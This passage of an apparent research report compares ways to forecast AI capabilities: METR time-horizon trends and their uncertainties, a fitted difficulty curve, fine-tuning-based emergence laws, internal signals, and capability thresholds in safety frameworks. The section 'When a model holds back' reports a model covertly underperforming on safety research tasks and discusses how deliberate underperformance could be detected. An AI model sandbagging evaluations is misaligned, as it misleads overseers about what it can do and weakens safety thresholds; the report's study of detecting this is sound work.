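METR had trouble adding reliable points to the trend for much of 2026. In January, it enlarged its test set from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But no task took more than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 could already at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 software tasks that Cotra counted above eight hours. The 95% confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This problem is common. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

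When a model is close to the limit of the tasks, its estimated horizon also depends heavily on how researchers fit the curve. In a note from March 2026, METR reports that turning all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes lowers its estimated horizon from 12 hours to nine. A few failures on trivial tasks make the curve fall more slowly, which keeps it higher for long tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the estimate to about seven hours, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of them. METR had also made a mistake in fitting the curves, and correcting it cut recent horizons by up to 20%.

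The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how this uncertainty affects the time horizons and their doubling time. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

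The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves it unchanged. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast date of an event by about four months. Stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

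Applying the trend to ordinary work can produce much larger errors. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons at 80% success with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so correcting forecasts by a fixed delay would not be enough. If the ratio stayed at 33, that delay would be five doublings, or about 18 months. METR also cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that its human completion times are for people new to a project.

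### Equal steps in time, unequal steps in difficulty

METR's chart makes every tenfold increase in human time look like the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Leaving out the terms for variation between tasks of the same length, their model is:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

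Here α is the AI model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. METR's method assumes that f is a straight line, but Nguyen and Fithian estimate its shape from the data.

Nguyen and Fithian found that f is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours. Their approach predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight line did on all 12 measures, though the advantage came largely from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the fitted curves were almost the same, and they do not dispute the exponential growth. METR's horizons also match a rescaled version of α almost exactly, so the chart may be a good record of ability on these tasks even where minutes are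 a poor unit for it.

Their result matters for forecasting because f could also be flat or steep for tasks longer than any in the set. Cotra gives a reason to expect a flat stretch. A one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long project usually has parts that different people can do. Once agents can consistently complete 80-hour tasks, they might be able to divide up much larger projects, and their horizon could then rise very quickly. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. If it did work, a trend fitted to shorter tasks would give no warning of the jump. An internal signal would give no warning either if the improvement came from better software for coordinating agents.

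### Fine-tuning as a middle way

Forecasters also have no trend to extrapolate if every existing model performs at chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a way to make forecasts from such models by fine-tuning them on the task. Fine-tuned models begin to beat chance earlier in pre-training than models that only see a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data moves this point earlier still.

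They describe performance on a task as:

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pre-training loss, B is its accuracy before the ability emerges, E is the loss at which the ability emerges, and A is how fast accuracy rises as the loss falls further. Suppose B is 25%, E is 1.9, and accuracy rises by 10 percentage points for every 0.1 that the loss falls below E. A model with a loss of 2.0 will score 25%, and one with a loss of 1.7 will score 45%.

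Snell and colleagues then fit what they call an emergence law, which gives E as a function of the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

The fit determines k, a and C. To forecast when an ordinary prompted model will gain the ability, they set D to the small number of examples in its prompt.

Tests of the method used open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, at checkpoints saved during pre-training. Models of different sizes behaved alike at the same loss, so checkpoints from a single run can replace a series of separately trained models. This is a considerable advantage for a developer who trains only one large model at a time.

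On four benchmarks, including school maths and multiple-choice exam questions, the law predicted the point of emergence to within 0.1 nats of loss, and often much more closely. In some cases it succeeded using models trained with a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to emerge. It also gives a probability for each possible point of emergence, and on two of the benchmarks most of the probability was close to the true point, with a moderately long tail.

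Larger models had already gained the ability on all four benchmarks, so these tests do not measure how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. The method also needs training examples, often at least a few hundred. That many maths problems are easy to collect, but records of that many successful month-long projects would be very hard to obtain.

### What each method can answer

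Snell and colleagues' method looks for abilities that a model is close to having. Like repeated sampling, it does this without reading the model's activations. The table compares it with a benchmark trend and with internal signals. The best figures for internal signals come from Howe's work on induction heads.

| | Benchmark trend | Emergence law | Internal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Months or years, with growing uncertainty | Up to a fourfold increase in compute, in some cases | About a sixth of the time to the event for induction heads, unknown for long tasks |
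| Known error | Often a factor of two either way in the horizon | Within 0.1 nats on four benchmarks | No false alarms in 33 small negative runs, unknown for long tasks |
| Access | Ability to run the model | Ability to train the model, plus checkpoints | Activations or weights, plus checkpoints |
| Main cost | Long tasks and human times for them | Training examples and many fine-tuning runs | Research to find a mechanism or build a probe |

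Benchmarks take more work to build as their tasks get longer. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so a 40-hour task needs about 160 hours of expert time, and a task that takes a month of full-time work needs about 640. Finding a precursor may take years of research, but once it is known, measuring it at a new checkpoint takes the same amount of work whether the capability involves hour-long or month-long tasks.

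None of these methods works well for a capability that nobody has thought of. A wide range of benchmarks may show that models are improving in general, but not which new ability is coming. A model's loss on ordinary text has the same limitation and can be hard to interpret. In a current case, OpenAI's data on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, have departed from their trend, while two broad indices of capability have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. If so, a model could get better at predicting the next token without improving as much on tasks that require long answers. The change in perplexity will have been an early warning if the indices later jump too, and a false alarm if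 they stay on trend.

The methods also suit different questions. A developer or government that wants to know when some model will be able to complete month-long projects should use the trend, since nobody can read the activations of a model that does not exist yet. But the trend cannot show whether the model now in training will be able to, because that model may turn out well above or below the trend. Testing its checkpoints shows only what they can do so far. An internal signal could help predict what the model will be able to do, if researchers found a reliable one for long tasks.

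A developer could also combine the two methods, using a benchmark trend to estimate how likely a capability is before any internal alarm goes off. In January, Cotra forecast a 20% chance of a horizon above 40 hours by the end of the year. If a developer applied that 20% to its next model, and its alarm always went off when the capability was present and had a false-alarm rate of 8.7%, an alarm would raise the probability to 74%. The starting figure would still be uncertain because, as Sarma and colleagues note, the field has too few resolved forecasts to show how well calibrated its forecasters are.

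### When a model holds back

Benchmark forecasts assume that a model's score reflects what it can do. This assumption can fail. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models covertly underperformed on safety research tasks. METR has reviewers look for cheating, which would inflate scores, and checks whether the token budget was too small, which would lower them. Deliberate or reluctant underperformance is harder to detect because it can look the same as a failure from lack of ability.

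When models hold back on benchmarks, the effect on a forecast depends on how this changes from one model to the next. If every model held back by the same proportion, measured horizons would be too short but the doubling time would be right. If more capable models held back more, the trend would flatten and forecasters would expect dangerous abilities later than they arrived. A developer can look for reluctance by giving a model matched tasks that differ only in their stated purpose, but this will miss a model that holds back equally on all of them.

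Internal signals might help because they do not depend on the model's final output. Jenner and colleagues' tests for look-ahead still worked on puzzles where the chess network Leela chose the wrong move. But Leela was not holding back on purpose, and if a probe finds information that a model does not act on, the model may be either unwilling or unable to use it. Fine-tuning might help distinguish the two. A model that has an ability but holds it back should need very few correct examples to improve, unless it also holds back during training.

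### What safety frameworks act on

Developers' safety frameworks call for stronger precautions once a model or company reaches certain capability thresholds. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy effective from July 2026 includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Cotra (2026) summarises its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the automation of research, rather than an increase in computing power or other inputs, is plausibly responsible.

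Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already met it, based on the policy and METR's investigation of how much AI is speeding up its work.

Cotra's summary of the conditions covers the pace of progress and its cause, but not signals from inside a model. However, Anthropic can meet the first condition by either observing or expecting faster progress, so a forecast could count. An internal signal could in principle support such a forecast if it had a good enough track record. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should also set clear triggers for revising their plans, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own or AI automating more than half of AI research. An outside observer could judge both without access to a model's activations.

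Within a framework, a developer could use an internal alarm to decide when to run the next round of behavioural tests early. The alarm would need a much better record before the developer could justify letting it trigger a capability threshold directly.
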